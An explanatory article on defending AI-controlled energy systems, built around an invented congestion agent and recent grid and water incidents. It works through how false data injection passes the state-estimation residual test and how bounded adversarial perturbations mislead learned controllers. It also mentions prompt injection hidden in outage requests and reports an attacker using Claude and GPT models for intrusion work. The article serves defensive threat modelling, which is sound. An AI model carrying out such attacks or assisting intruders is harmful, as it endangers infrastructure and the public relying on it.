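# Protecting AI-controlled energy systems and other critical infrastructure against malicious interference

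## What AI controls in an energy system

An electric power system links power stations, wind and solar farms, batteries and customers through a network of lines and transformers. Engineers have used computers to monitor and control that network for decades. Many grid operators now add models that learn from data. Some forecast demand, some suggest how to deal with a fault, and a few send commands to equipment without human approval. Governments treat electricity, like water, gas and transport, as critical infrastructure because so much else depends on it. Protecting an AI-controlled energy system against malicious interference means making its models hard to mislead and keeping the power on if someone misleads them anyway.

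How much harm a misled model can do depends on which physical limits of the grid its output can push against.

### Balance, voltage and line limits

Power lines store almost no energy, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America, shows whether they match. When consumption exceeds generation, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops; a surplus raises it. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, corrects deviations with "control energy", extra or reduced output that it activates at short notice, as Steiner explains in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*. Operators also hold reserves against forecasting errors, but demand can exceed even a pessimistic plan. During the cold in Texas in February 2021, it reached 69 gigawatts, above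 the 67 planned for an "extreme" winter peak, according to figures Kroposki presented in *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). If supply and demand differ too much, protective equipment cuts off customers to save the rest of the grid.

Frequency is nearly the same across a whole interconnected grid. Voltage, roughly the electrical pressure at a point, differs from place to place, and operators correct it locally with transformer settings, generators and the power electronics of solar plants and batteries. Equipment tolerates only a narrow range of voltage. High voltage damages insulation, and very low voltage can spread and lead to a collapse.

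Heat limits how much power a line can carry. Current warms the conductor, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever is underneath it. Heating takes time, so a line can carry more for a few minutes than it can all day. The example from here on is an invented line with a continuous rating of 100 megawatts (MW) and a 15-minute rating of 120 MW. All numbers for this line are illustrative.

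Operators cannot directly set how much power each line carries, because power divides among parallel paths according to their electrical properties. When one line fails, its flow moves to the others at once. The N-1 rule therefore requires that the grid still run within its limits after the loss of any one element, meaning a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose the loss of a neighbouring line would push another 30 MW onto the example line. The operator must then hold the example line at 90 MW or less, so that the worst single loss would bring it to no more than 120 MW and leave 15 minutes to get it back under 100 MW. Running the line at 95 MW would break the rule, because the same loss would take it to 125 MW.

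### What the control room sees

Grid operators use operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. The core OT system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects field measurements and sends commands to breakers and transformers.

The raw measurements contain gaps and contradictions. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a line that shows a flow of 58 MW while its breakers show as open. Either a measurement is wrong or the computer's map of the network is out of date. To resolve such conflicts, a state estimation program takes in more measurements than it needs and calculates the voltages across the grid that fit them best. It usually does this by minimising the sum of squared differences between each measured value and the value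 those voltages would physically produce, with more weight on the more accurate meters. Every line flow can then be calculated from the voltages.

According to Choi and colleagues, transmission control rooms typically complete state estimation within 60 seconds and solve about 99.9% of cases, using conventional mathematics and no machine learning. A solution can still be wrong if enough of its inputs are wrong. Another program, contingency analysis, then simulates the loss of one element at a time to check the N-1 rule.

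AI is entering control rooms that are already heavily automated, and operators have reasons to be selective about new tools. In *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) drew on decades of control-room experience to list what operators want from a new tool. Among other things, it must be accurate, be available around the clock, and let them take manual control when it malfunctions. Alarm overload, however, gives them a reason to adopt AI. Choi and colleagues say a normal day brings about 1,000 alarms and estimate, from the number of components in the Texas network, that the 2021 storm could have brought more than 100,000 a day.

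### Where AI sits

Engineers commonly describe industrial control systems with the Purdue model, which stacks equipment and computers in levels, from the physical process at the bottom to the business network at the top. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries, follows the same model, as the news site ClearanceJobs reports. Factories inspired the levels, and they fit a grid spread over thousands of kilometres only loosely. One reasonable mapping looks like this:

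| Purdue level | What it holds in a power system | AI that could sit there | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lines, transformers, breakers, sensors | None: this is the physical process | Instantaneous |
| 1 | Protective relays, voltage regulators, controllers of batteries and solar inverters | Learned local controllers | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2 | Substation computers and local operator screens | Fault and anomaly detection, coordination of one site | Seconds |
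| 3 | Control centre: SCADA servers, state estimation, dispatch | Forecasts, advice, automatic selection of actions | Minutes to hours |
| 4–5 | Business networks, maintenance planning, office software, outside connections | Document search, planning aids, general-purpose chatbots | Hours to months |

Defenders use the layers to limit traffic between levels to a few guarded points, above all between the control centre and the business network. AI strains this arrangement because a single model can depend on levels that engineers spent years separating. A forecasting model, for example, may run at Level 3, learn from archives at Level 4 and take its weather data from the internet. CISA also warns of risks that don't require an attacker, such as models of the physical process becoming outdated and AI leading to safety processes being bypassed.

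### Four uses, and what is running

A model's level in the stack is a poor guide to its autonomy, which depends on who acts on its output. The least autonomous models supply a number or a summary. More autonomous models propose an action that a person carries out, or carry out the action themselves once a person approves. In a fully closed loop, the model's output goes to the equipment without approval, and people supervise.

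Forecasting is the most established use. The model uses weather data, past demand and telemetry from meters or batteries to predict values for the coming hours or days. It does not directly change anything on the grid. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian hydropower utility, put neural networks into production in October 2023, according to the trade publication Verdict, and now uses them as its main model for demand. The older models still run alongside, and staff step in when the forecasts differ widely. On a hot day in May 2024, one older model predicted a routine fall in demand that did not happen, and an operator had to correct its forecast by 1,500 MW. The neural network's forecast was right. Hydro-Québec chose this example itself, but the comparison is fair because the models were running in parallel.

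ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) gives an unusually clear account of how one grid operator uses AI. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast the charge left in batteries and the demand of large flexible customers up to a week ahead, with hourly updates. The shortest forecast covers two hours in five-minute steps. In August 2025, ERCOT was still developing a tool to detect anomalies in market prices. It lists nearly everything else, including help with real-time decisions, as potential uses.

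Forecasts and other data feeds can cause harm because the software that receives them may act on them without a person checking first. ERCOT traced most pricing anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generation, and some problems could stay undetected for over six months. Those were errors rather than attacks, but deliberately falsified data could reach the program in the same way.

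The second use is advising operators. The model reads the current state of the grid, or a forecast of it, and proposes an action within minutes, but a person decides and sends the command. Swissgrid's experience suggests that this arrangement can be unstable. The company built a tool, the Optimizer, that recommended which control energy to activate. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, Steiner recounts, and then removed the manual step.

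Swissgrid's "Optimizer Autopilot" is the clearest current case of closed-loop control by AI in a national control room. Swissgrid put it into operation between January and May 2025. The software predicts how much control energy the grid will soon need, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators oversee the process and regularly check the results. Swissgrid credits it with saving tens of millions of francs. The autopilot can change the output of contracted suppliers. This matters a great deal for balancing the system, but it is one of many tasks in that control room.

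Closed loops are also appearing on the demand side. In Britain, National Grid and Emerald AI ran a trial from 15 to 19 December 2025 in which software slowed non-critical computing jobs in a data centre in response to grid conditions. National Grid said it would review the results before deciding on any wider rollout, according to Verdict.

The fourth use is language-model assistants, which mostly read text such as procedures, outage requests and alarm lists. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which also oversees reliability for much of the western United States, uses such a system to review planned outages. CAISO receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generation out of service and another 200 for transmission equipment. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that several language-model agents check over 500 next-day requests in under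 eight minutes each night, flag anomalies and answer questions about procedures with citations. Another agent monitors critical outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro works for OATI, the vendor, and gives speeds and volumes but no error rates, so his account shows little about how often the system is wrong, though it is good evidence that the system is in use. Even with human review, a missed conflict between two outages could matter, because the reviewers' decisions determine which lines and generators are out of service the next day.

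Assistants for live operation are at an earlier stage. The US National Laboratory of the Rockies is developing eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid, and is also developing a related alarm tool. In a mock-up that Kroposki showed, the assistant groups alarms, explains a likely cause and asks the operator yes-or-no questions, including whether to redispatch generation. The operator answers in a chat window, but a "yes" would have physical consequences. By June 2026, the alarm tool was running on the laboratory's own premises with federal research funding, according to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026).

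None of these operators has given a model control of the whole grid. Their cases support the judgement in *Market Insight*, by the analyst firm Verdantix, that AI adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but remains limited in real-time autonomous control.

### The congestion agent

The running example, a congestion agent, goes one step beyond that picture. It is a learned controller that reads line flows every five minutes and recommends or takes actions to relieve overloads. It might shift output from one generator to another, discharge a battery, or open and close breakers in a substation to reroute power. Its designers train it, usually in a simulator such as Grid2Op, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. ERCOT lists congestion management among the possible uses of RL in the power industry, but not among its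 own current uses.

The agent sits at Level 3 and sends its commands down through SCADA. In the advisory version an operator approves each action, while the closed-loop version acts without approval. Time is short in both. Suppose the example line is carrying 90 MW when its neighbour fails, just after the agent has taken a reading. The flow jumps to 120 MW and the 15-minute allowance begins. The agent detects the overload at its next reading, five minutes later, and has a second chance to respond at ten minutes. The third reading comes as the allowance runs out, so there is time for only two useful decisions, and generators need time to respond to either. If an operator takes four minutes to consider the advice, those minutes also count against the 15.

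### Robustness, resilience, security and functional safety

People use these words loosely, but a system can have one of the properties and lack the others. A single fault on the example line shows the difference. The line carries 110 MW, but the agent receives a reading of 85 MW. At 85 MW the line would be within its rating and satisfy the N-1 rule, so the agent has no reason to act, even though the conductor is heating up.

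Robustness is the ability to keep performing acceptably while an input or component is disturbed. A robust agent would bring the line back under 100 MW in time despite the false reading, for instance by also using measurements from neighbouring lines that contradict that reading. Resilience is the ability to limit the loss from a disturbance and recover from it. Once the agent has failed, resilience affects how many customers lose power and how soon they get it back.

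Security is protection against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. It concerns whether an intruder could change the reading and whether anyone would notice. If a worn sensor produced the same 85 MW reading, the agent would be just as wrong, but there would be no security breach.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective function working correctly when something else fails. Here, a relay performs that function by measuring the current independently and disconnecting the line before it sags dangerously. A relay that works correctly can still leave the operator with a worse problem, because the 110 MW moves immediately to the remaining lines, and if one of those overloads and trips too, the outage spreads.

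## Writing the threat model

A worn sensor or an intruder can produce the false 85 MW reading described above. The intruder is harder to design against, because a person can choose which reading to falsify and when. Engineers therefore write a threat model, which states who may attack, what they can read and change, what they know and what they want. Engineers need this model to judge whether a controller is robust, because robustness depends on which attacker the controller should withstand.

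Writing the threat model has four steps: listing the AI components and everything that depends on them, marking the channels an outsider could influence, describing the attacker, and ranking the possible attacks by their physical consequences.

### Components and channels

The inventory covers much more than the model. For the congestion agent, it includes the trained model file, the simulator and archive the agent learned from, and the software that turns measurements into inputs and choices into SCADA commands. It also includes data that other teams maintain, such as breaker positions, demand forecasts and the stored ratings of each line. The last group is everything that acts on the agent's output, such as generators, the battery, breakers, and the operator reading the screen. Software that acts on its inputs without any check, like ERCOT's dispatch program, also belongs in this group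 and is easy to miss.

For each item, the engineer then asks who outside the control room could alter it. The usual channels are measurements, training data, model files, commands, text that a language model reads, and vendor connections. Listing channels works better than listing known attacks, because the same harm can arrive by several routes. Suppose the example line carries 110 MW and an attacker wants the agent to ignore it. The attacker could falsify the flow reading, and a defence that only checks flow readings would catch that, but it would miss three other attacks. The attacker could leave every measurement true and raise the line's stored ratings from 100 and 120 MW to 130 and 150 MW, which would raise the N-1 limit from 90 to 120 MW and make 110 MW look acceptable. They could also block the agent's command after it has made the right decision, or tamper with its training data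 months earlier.

Attackers can use some channels without breaking into the utility. In November 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were targeting refrigeration controllers and could force equipment into continuous heating and defrost cycles, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*. The agencies were worried about spoiled goods and fires, but these cycles would also change electricity demand. The grid operator's demand readings would be accurate even though an attacker had caused the change.

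### What attackers have done

Incident reports are the best check on a threat model, and the most detailed recent ones come from Poland. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing remote-access devices that did not require a second login factor. They logged in to substation equipment, often with default passwords, and corrupted or erased its software. Grid operators could no longer communicate with the farms or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to analyses that CERT Polska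 cites, even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

Between March and July, an intruder explored the network of the large heat and power plant, paying particular attention to machines with "scada" in their names. In December, attackers tried to erase the plant's computers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were responsible for both intrusions.

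A third part of the incident became public only in August 2026. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes an attack on a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The attackers began at a wind farm they had already broken into. The farm had a mobile router on a private network that the local grid operator used to communicate with such sites. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. Through that controller, the attackers reached the plant's OT network and explored it for a week. On 29 December they stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Staff restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor power.

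An inventory at that plant could easily have missed this channel, because the network was private and belonged to someone else. CERT Polska found that the same configuration is common in Poland and believes it is common elsewhere. It recommends that organisations trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot control or verify its security.

In the United States, the 2026 campaigns targeted programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an April warning from the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE and CNMF, reports that an Iranian-affiliated group had been disrupting internet-connected controllers in the water, energy and government sectors since at least March. The group copied the controllers'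 project files, which contain their programs, and altered the data on operators' displays. The agencies widened the warning on 22 July to cover more manufacturers. WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, says in *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory (AA26-097A)* (2026) that a successful attacker could change control logic and disable alarms and shutdown functions without the operators knowing.

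Four days after that update, a coordinated attack began on more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. One city's water plant went offline and another city ran some equipment by hand, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). Officials had not attributed the attack to anyone. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency soon reported disruptions in at least seven states, as Turan wrote in *FBI warns of cyberattacks targeting US water systems after incidents in Minnesota* (2026). Utilities could no longer monitor or control the controllers because attackers had changed their network addresses and passwords. The effects included pressure loss and flooding.

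AI appears in these reports as an attacker's tool. The most detailed case is in *AI in the Breach*, a report by the OT security company Dragos on an intrusion at a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. An unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the data they collected. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems, Claude identified one server as a gateway towards the control systems, researched the vendor's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the OT environment. Dragos concluded that AI had cut the time needed to develop tools from days or weeks to hours but had added no new OT-specific capability.

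Later reports mostly fit that conclusion. In August, five US agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers and disguising the scripts as monitoring software (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The agencies judged the activity to be reconnaissance and preparation. On 30 November, CISA said that AI attack frameworks increase the speed and scale of attacks but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). AI-written tools can also be poor. CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote the file-destroying script that the attackers used on the Polish manufacturer. The script's overwriting method was apparently meant to save time but was slower in practice.

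None of these reports describes an attack that targeted an AI model running infrastructure. They cover only some incidents, so such an attack may have happened without appearing in them. The lack of cases is also weak evidence of safety. Few operators let a model act on the grid without approval, so attackers have had few such models to attack. An attack that misleads a model could also be hard to recognise. The smaller Polish plant at first blamed its stopped turbine on a contractor's mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day.

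### Describing the attacker

A usable description covers access, knowledge, budget, timing and aim, in enough detail that a tester could play the part.

Access means where the attacker starts and what they can reach from there. Read and write access need separate entries, since an attacker who can see every line flow may be able to change only a few. For the congestion agent, one compromised substation is a reasonable starting point, because the attackers in the Polish case took over equipment at more than 30 sites of that type. We assume that an attacker there can alter two of the six flow measurements on and around the example line.

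An attacker may only be able to watch a learned model's actions, or may have a complete copy of the model. It is safer to assume they have a copy. The group in the April advisory took controllers' project files, and a trained model is also a file that an intruder can copy. Attackers' knowledge of the surrounding plant is often less complete. At the smaller Polish plant, the attackers began one network scan at the SCADA system's address, which suggests they had already identified it, but they failed to connect to some equipment, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete.

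Threat models often limit the attacker's skill or working hours, but AI has made those poor limits. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse and concluded that technical skill no longer separates low-risk actors from high-risk ones. The distinguishing factor is now orchestration, roughly how well an actor coordinates tools and steps. A limit on how many separate meters or sites the attacker controls is more reliable. AI can help an intruder reach more of them, but the defender can count them and make each one harder to reach.

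Timing matters a great deal in an attack on the congestion agent. After the example line's neighbour fails, the agent may get only two useful readings, and an attacker who falsifies both can use up the 15-minute allowance. The same false readings on a quiet afternoon might achieve nothing. Attackers may be patient enough to wait for the right moment, since those at the smaller Polish plant attacked eleven days after their first recorded activity on its network.

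An attacker's aim determines which of the agent's mistakes count as successes for the attacker. The attackers in the Polish case wanted destruction, but they also changed passwords and network addresses to slow down repairs, so a threat model should cover the recovery period too. Other attackers may want money. For example, a generator owner who is paid to change output could profit if the agent wrongly detected congestion, and would want the grid to keep running.

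### Ranking by physical consequence

The last step is to rank the attacks. The more useful criteria are the worst thing the agent could do or fail to do, how many megawatts are involved, how quickly the harm develops, and which protection would still work. Ranking by novelty or by the number of compromised devices gives misleading results. In the Polish case, the attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 farms without interrupting generation, while a single intrusion at the smaller plant stopped a turbine.

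Hiding an overload from the congestion agent ranks above cutting off its measurements. If the measurements stop, the operators know that the agent has no data and can take over. If a false reading hides the 110 MW flow, nobody intervenes until the line's relay disconnects it. Suppose a neighbouring line with the same ratings was carrying 80 MW and picks up 50 MW of the 110. It now carries 130 MW, above even its 15-minute rating, and may trip as well. Phantom congestion ranks below both because its main effect is unnecessary cost.

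An attack belongs higher on the list if it exploits something that several sites or operators share. CERT Polska noted that the industry commonly reuses accounts and passwords across several sites, so one stolen password can give an attacker access to many of them. Similarly, if ten operators buy a model from the same supplier, a tampered update could hide overloads on ten grids at once, so it belongs above an attack through one substation.

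Likelihood matters too, but it is hard to estimate for deliberate attacks, and past frequencies are a poor guide when the systems are new. Likelihood estimates are most useful for prioritizing among attacks with similar consequences.

### What the public catalogues cover

Three public catalogues help an engineer find attacks they would otherwise miss. The example of a false reading that hides an overload shows where each is useful.

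ATT&CK for ICS, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists what intruders do to industrial control systems, from first access to physical impact. CERT Polska used it to classify the attacks on the farms. The entries include the use of default credentials, corrupted firmware, "loss of view" and "loss of control". For the congestion agent, the catalogue helps trace how an intruder gets into the substation and falsifies the reading, but it helps much less in explaining why a learned model responds badly to that reading. The US agencies classified the August activity using an AI entry from the main ATT&CK catalogue, but that entry covers attackers obtaining AI for their own use.

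MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on the AI model itself, including poisoned training data, tampered model files, inputs crafted to mislead a model, and prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text that a language model wrongly obeys. Some of its case studies are real incidents and others are researchers' demonstrations, so an entry in ATLAS does not mean that criminals are using the technique. Its categories of harm apply to AI systems in general, so they offer little help in distinguishing a needless battery discharge from a tripped power line.

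NIST AI 100-2, from the US standards institute, is a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most useful for describing the attacker precisely. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In its terms, the hidden overload is an integrity attack at deployment time by an attacker who controls part of the input and has full ("white-box") knowledge of the model. A "black-box" attacker could only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The taxonomy does not trace the intruder's path through a substation, and it has no grid model to show whether a 25 MW error matters.

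An engineer therefore needs ATT&CK for ICS to describe how an attacker could reach the model, and the other two to describe how the attacker could then attack it. To rank the threats, the engineer also needs a power-flow study of their own grid, which no general catalogue can provide.

### Which weaknesses to fix first

People in the field disagree about how much of a limited security budget should go to the AI itself. Those who would spend less on it point to incidents in which attackers got in through default passwords, internet-connected controllers and networks that let too many devices communicate with each other. The security company Securin makes this case in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*. Its chief executive, Srinivas Mukkamala, says attackers use "equipment nobody knew was connected or passwords nobody bothered to change". In the July attacks on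 water systems, attackers took control without exploiting conventional software vulnerabilities. On 17 November, Securin still found 791 controllers of a single type reachable online. Securin sells security services, so it has an interest in the argument, but CERT Polska and the US agencies describe the same weaknesses. CISA's statement that AI tools exploit familiar weaknesses also supports this side.

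The other side argues that AI opens routes of attack that these fixes don't close. A supplier with valid credentials can deliver poisoned data over an encrypted link. A market participant authorised to submit outage requests can hide instructions for the AI in the text of one. Passwords and firewalls let both through because the sender is authorised and only the content is harmful. To address such risks, CISA and its partners recommend comprehensive threat modelling in their guidance on agentic AI, and advise against giving agents broad access, especially to critical systems.

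Much of the disagreement goes away if one asks, for each channel, whether the attacker needs access that ordinary security would deny them. An outsider usually has to get into a substation or its communications to falsify a flow reading, so better passwords and network separation also protect the agent. These measures do much less against harmful content from an authorised sender. Defending against that requires checking the content itself or limiting what the model can do with it.

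For an operator that still has default passwords or internet-connected controllers, the incidents are a strong reason to fix those first, because an intruder who can command a breaker does not need to fool the agent that normally commands it. But some protection for the AI should not wait. Restricting an agent's permissions is easy during design and much harder once other systems and staff depend on its freedom to act. The more an operator lets a model do without approval, the weaker the argument for postponing that work.

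### A threat model for the congestion agent

The table applies the four steps to the closed-loop version of the agent. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Level 3 agent that reads line flows every five minutes, changes generator output, discharges a battery and switches breakers without approval |
| What the agent depends on | SCADA measurements, breaker positions, stored line ratings, state estimation, demand forecasts, the outage schedule, the simulator and training archive, the supplier's updates |
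| What depends on the agent | The example line and its neighbours, contracted generators, the battery, operators who rely on its screen |
| Attacker's starting point | One substation, including its mobile link, or the model supplier's network |
| What the attacker can read | Flows that the substation reports, the agent's past actions |
| What the attacker can change from the substation | Two of the six flow measurements on and around the example line, by any amount |
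| What the attacker can change through the supplier | Up to 1% of the training records, or one model update |
| Knowledge | A full copy of the model, partial knowledge of the grid |
| Budget | One substation or one supplier, no limit on computing or AI assistance |
| Timing | Three weeks of undetected access; can wait for a neighbouring line to fail |
| Aim | Keep the example line overloaded until its relay disconnects it; alternatively, profit from needless changes in generation |
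| Consequences, worst first | (1) A tampered update hides overloads at several operators. (2) False readings hide an overload on the example line. (3) Measurements stop and operators take over. (4) Phantom congestion wastes money. |
| Out of scope | Physical sabotage, control-room insiders, direct commands to breakers, tampering with protective relays; the operator's general security plan covers these |
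| When to review | New data source, new model version, more autonomy, or an incident that reveals a new route |

The limits in the "can change" rows are the hardest to set, and threat models often get them wrong in one of two opposite ways.

Tests can't help anyone choose between a good design and a bad one if they assume an attacker who can do anything, as some authors do out of caution. Suppose the attacker can rewrite all six measurements and every other input to the agent. They can then make a grid with 110 MW on the example line look identical to a healthy grid with 85 MW. The agent receives the same input in both cases, so it has to respond the same way, however well its designers trained it, and no agent could pass the test. An operator should still plan for the loss of every measurement, but that plan has to rely on independent relays and manual control.

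The opposite mistake is to test only with small random noise. Suppose the line carries 101 MW, slightly above its continuous rating, and the tester adds a random error between −2 and +2 MW to each reading, with every value in that range equally likely. A reading is at or below 100 MW only if the error is −1 MW or lower, which happens a quarter of the time. The chance of missing the overload three times in a row is one in 64, so the agent will look reliable. An attacker limited to the same 2 MW would subtract it every time, so the agent would always read 99 MW and never see the overload.

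## Attacks through measurements and demand

Falsifying a reading by 2 MW can hide only a slight overload from the congestion agent. Larger falsifications are more likely to be detected, because state estimation checks whether the grid's readings are consistent with one another. Engineers developed this check to find faulty meters, and it also catches crude attacks. It misses false readings that are consistent with one another and attacks that change the demand for power without tampering with the meters.

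### The residual test

State estimation treats every reading as the value that the grid's true state would produce, plus a small meter error. Engineers often simplify the physics to a linear "DC" model, in which

z = Hx + e

Here z lists the m readings and e their errors. The n unknowns in x determine every flow. In this model they are the voltage angles, which measure how far the voltage wave at each substation runs ahead of or behind a reference. The matrix H describes how the lines connect the substations and how easily each line carries power. The program calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and then the residual z − Hx̂, the gap between each reading and the value the estimate implies. If the overall size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms from ordinary meter errors they will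 tolerate.

In a simple example, three substations, A, B and C, are joined in a triangle by identical lines. The line from A to B carries 60 MW, the line from B to C 20 MW, and the line from A to C 80 MW. The difference in voltage angle between A and C is the same along either route, so the first two flows must add up to the third. Any two flows therefore determine the remaining one, and if each line has a meter, the operator has one redundant reading.

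Suppose an attacker lowers the A–C reading from 80 to 65 MW. The other two still add up to 80 MW, which leaves a mismatch of 15 MW. The best-fitting estimate spreads this mismatch evenly and gives flows of 55, 15 and 70 MW, so each reading is 5 MW from its estimate. If the meters have a typical error of 1 MW (one standard deviation) and the operator accepts a false alarm in 1% of cases, the alarm threshold is a mismatch of about 4.5 MW, so the attack triggers the alarm. But because all three readings differ from their estimates by the same amount, the operator can't tell which one is false. Identifying it would take more spare readings.

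### False readings that fit together

False data injection means altering measurements so that the control system acts on a false picture of the grid. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed that a coordinated alteration of any size can pass the residual test.

In the triangle, the attacker lowers the A–C reading from 80 to 65 MW as before, and also lowers the A–B reading from 60 to 45 MW. The 45 and 20 add up to 65, so the residual is zero. The operator sees no sign of a problem and sees substation C receiving 85 MW when it is receiving 100.

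In general, if the attacker adds Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the residual does not change. The altered readings are the ones the grid would have produced in a different state. Researchers had already developed methods for finding several related meter errors at once, but those methods rely on the same residual, so they miss the same attacks.

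Securing two of the three meters restores detection. If the attacker cannot alter the A–B and B–C readings, any significant change to the A–C reading means the readings no longer add up. Securing only the B–C meter would not help here, because the attack never changed its reading.

In a longer journal version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an alteration that passes. The triangle has three readings and two unknowns, so any two meters are enough. The defender must therefore secure at least n independent meters, meaning that none of their readings follows from the others. The largest grid in the study had 1,122 readings and 300 unknowns, so its operator would have to secure at least 300 meters.

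### What the attacker must know and control

An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer than that. Liu and colleagues tested their attacks on five standard grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the points where lines meet. In every grid, four meters were enough to introduce some undetected error. Shifting one particular unknown by a chosen amount typically took about ten meters. Controlling meters at random was much less effective. With a random 30% of the meters, the attacker had about a 60% chance of finding an undetectable alteration in the 300-bus grid and about a 10% chance in the 118-bus grid.

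The attacker needs to alter only a few meters because each substation connects to only a few others, so false information about one substation affects only the readings nearby. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) also notes that undetectable attacks usually require coordination across many meters, but that the structure of a grid can reduce the number. Extra meters make the attack harder. If the operator of the triangle also measured the net power entering or leaving each substation, the attacker would have to alter five of the six readings to achieve the same deception.

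In the threat model for the congestion agent, the attacker controls two of the six flow readings around the example line. In some layouts, two are enough because they come from the only meters affected by one substation's voltage angle. An operator can calculate which meters each substation's angle affects and use the results to decide which to secure first.

The attacker also needs to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes a line out of service. Liu and colleagues note that this information is normally available only in control centres. Imperfect knowledge of H limits how much the attacker can change the readings without being detected. Suppose their model of the triangle is out of date, so that for every 15 MW they take off the A–B reading, they take only 12 MW off the A–C reading. The readings become 45, 20 and 68 MW. Ignoring ordinary meter errors, the mismatch is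 3 MW, which is within the test's tolerance. If the attacker doubles both changes, the readings become 30, 20 and 56 MW, and the 6 MW mismatch sets off the alarm.

Keeping H secret is only a partial defence, because an attacker may be able to learn it from recorded measurements. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) studies attackers who do this. An intruder confined to one substation would miss most of the grid's readings, because they never pass through it.

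Real grids also make the attack harder because they run on alternating current, for which the exact equations relating voltages to flows are nonlinear. An alteration that fits the DC model leaves a small error in the full equations, and the error grows with the size of the alteration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit their attacks' effect on large grids, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. But they also cite later work by Sandberg and colleagues, who used the full AC model to design an attack on a single flow reading that required less knowledge of the grid. Operators therefore should not rely on the nonlinearity to protect them.

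The congestion agent's vulnerability to false readings depends heavily on whether it uses raw measurements or the output of state estimation. A single false reading of 85 MW on a line carrying 110 MW would mislead an agent that uses raw measurements. State estimation would probably flag the reading if there were enough other meters nearby.

### Small changes to a model's inputs

With false data injection, the agent may respond sensibly to data that is badly wrong. Learned models are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to a model's input, usually of bounded size, chosen to make the model err. These can cause a bad response even when the altered data is almost correct.

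To study such attacks, researchers fix a set of allowed changes and an objective. The set might let the attacker move every reading by up to 5%, or move a few readings by any amount. If s is the list of true readings, δ the change and π(s) the action that the controller takes, a common version of the problem is:

maximise the distance between π(s + δ) and π(s), with the size of δ at most ε

The attacker may instead aim for a physical outcome, such as overloading a particular line. Against a forecaster, the attacker might try to push predicted demand as low as possible.

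Even if the error in each input is limited to a small amount, the error in the forecast can be large. For example, a toy forecaster takes 40 inputs, and a change of 1 MW in any of them moves the forecast by 0.5 MW, up for some inputs and down for others. Random errors of up to 2 MW in each input mostly cancel and typically move the forecast by about 4 MW. An attacker who knows the direction of each effect can make all 40 errors push the forecast the same way, which moves it by 40 MW. Neural networks often behave almost linearly over small changes, and they may have thousands of inputs. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the direction of each effect. An attacker without a copy can estimate the directions by submitting slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs.

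A 40 MW forecast error wastes a little money on a night of low demand, but before a winter peak it could leave the operator short of generation, especially if dispatch software uses the forecast without a human check.

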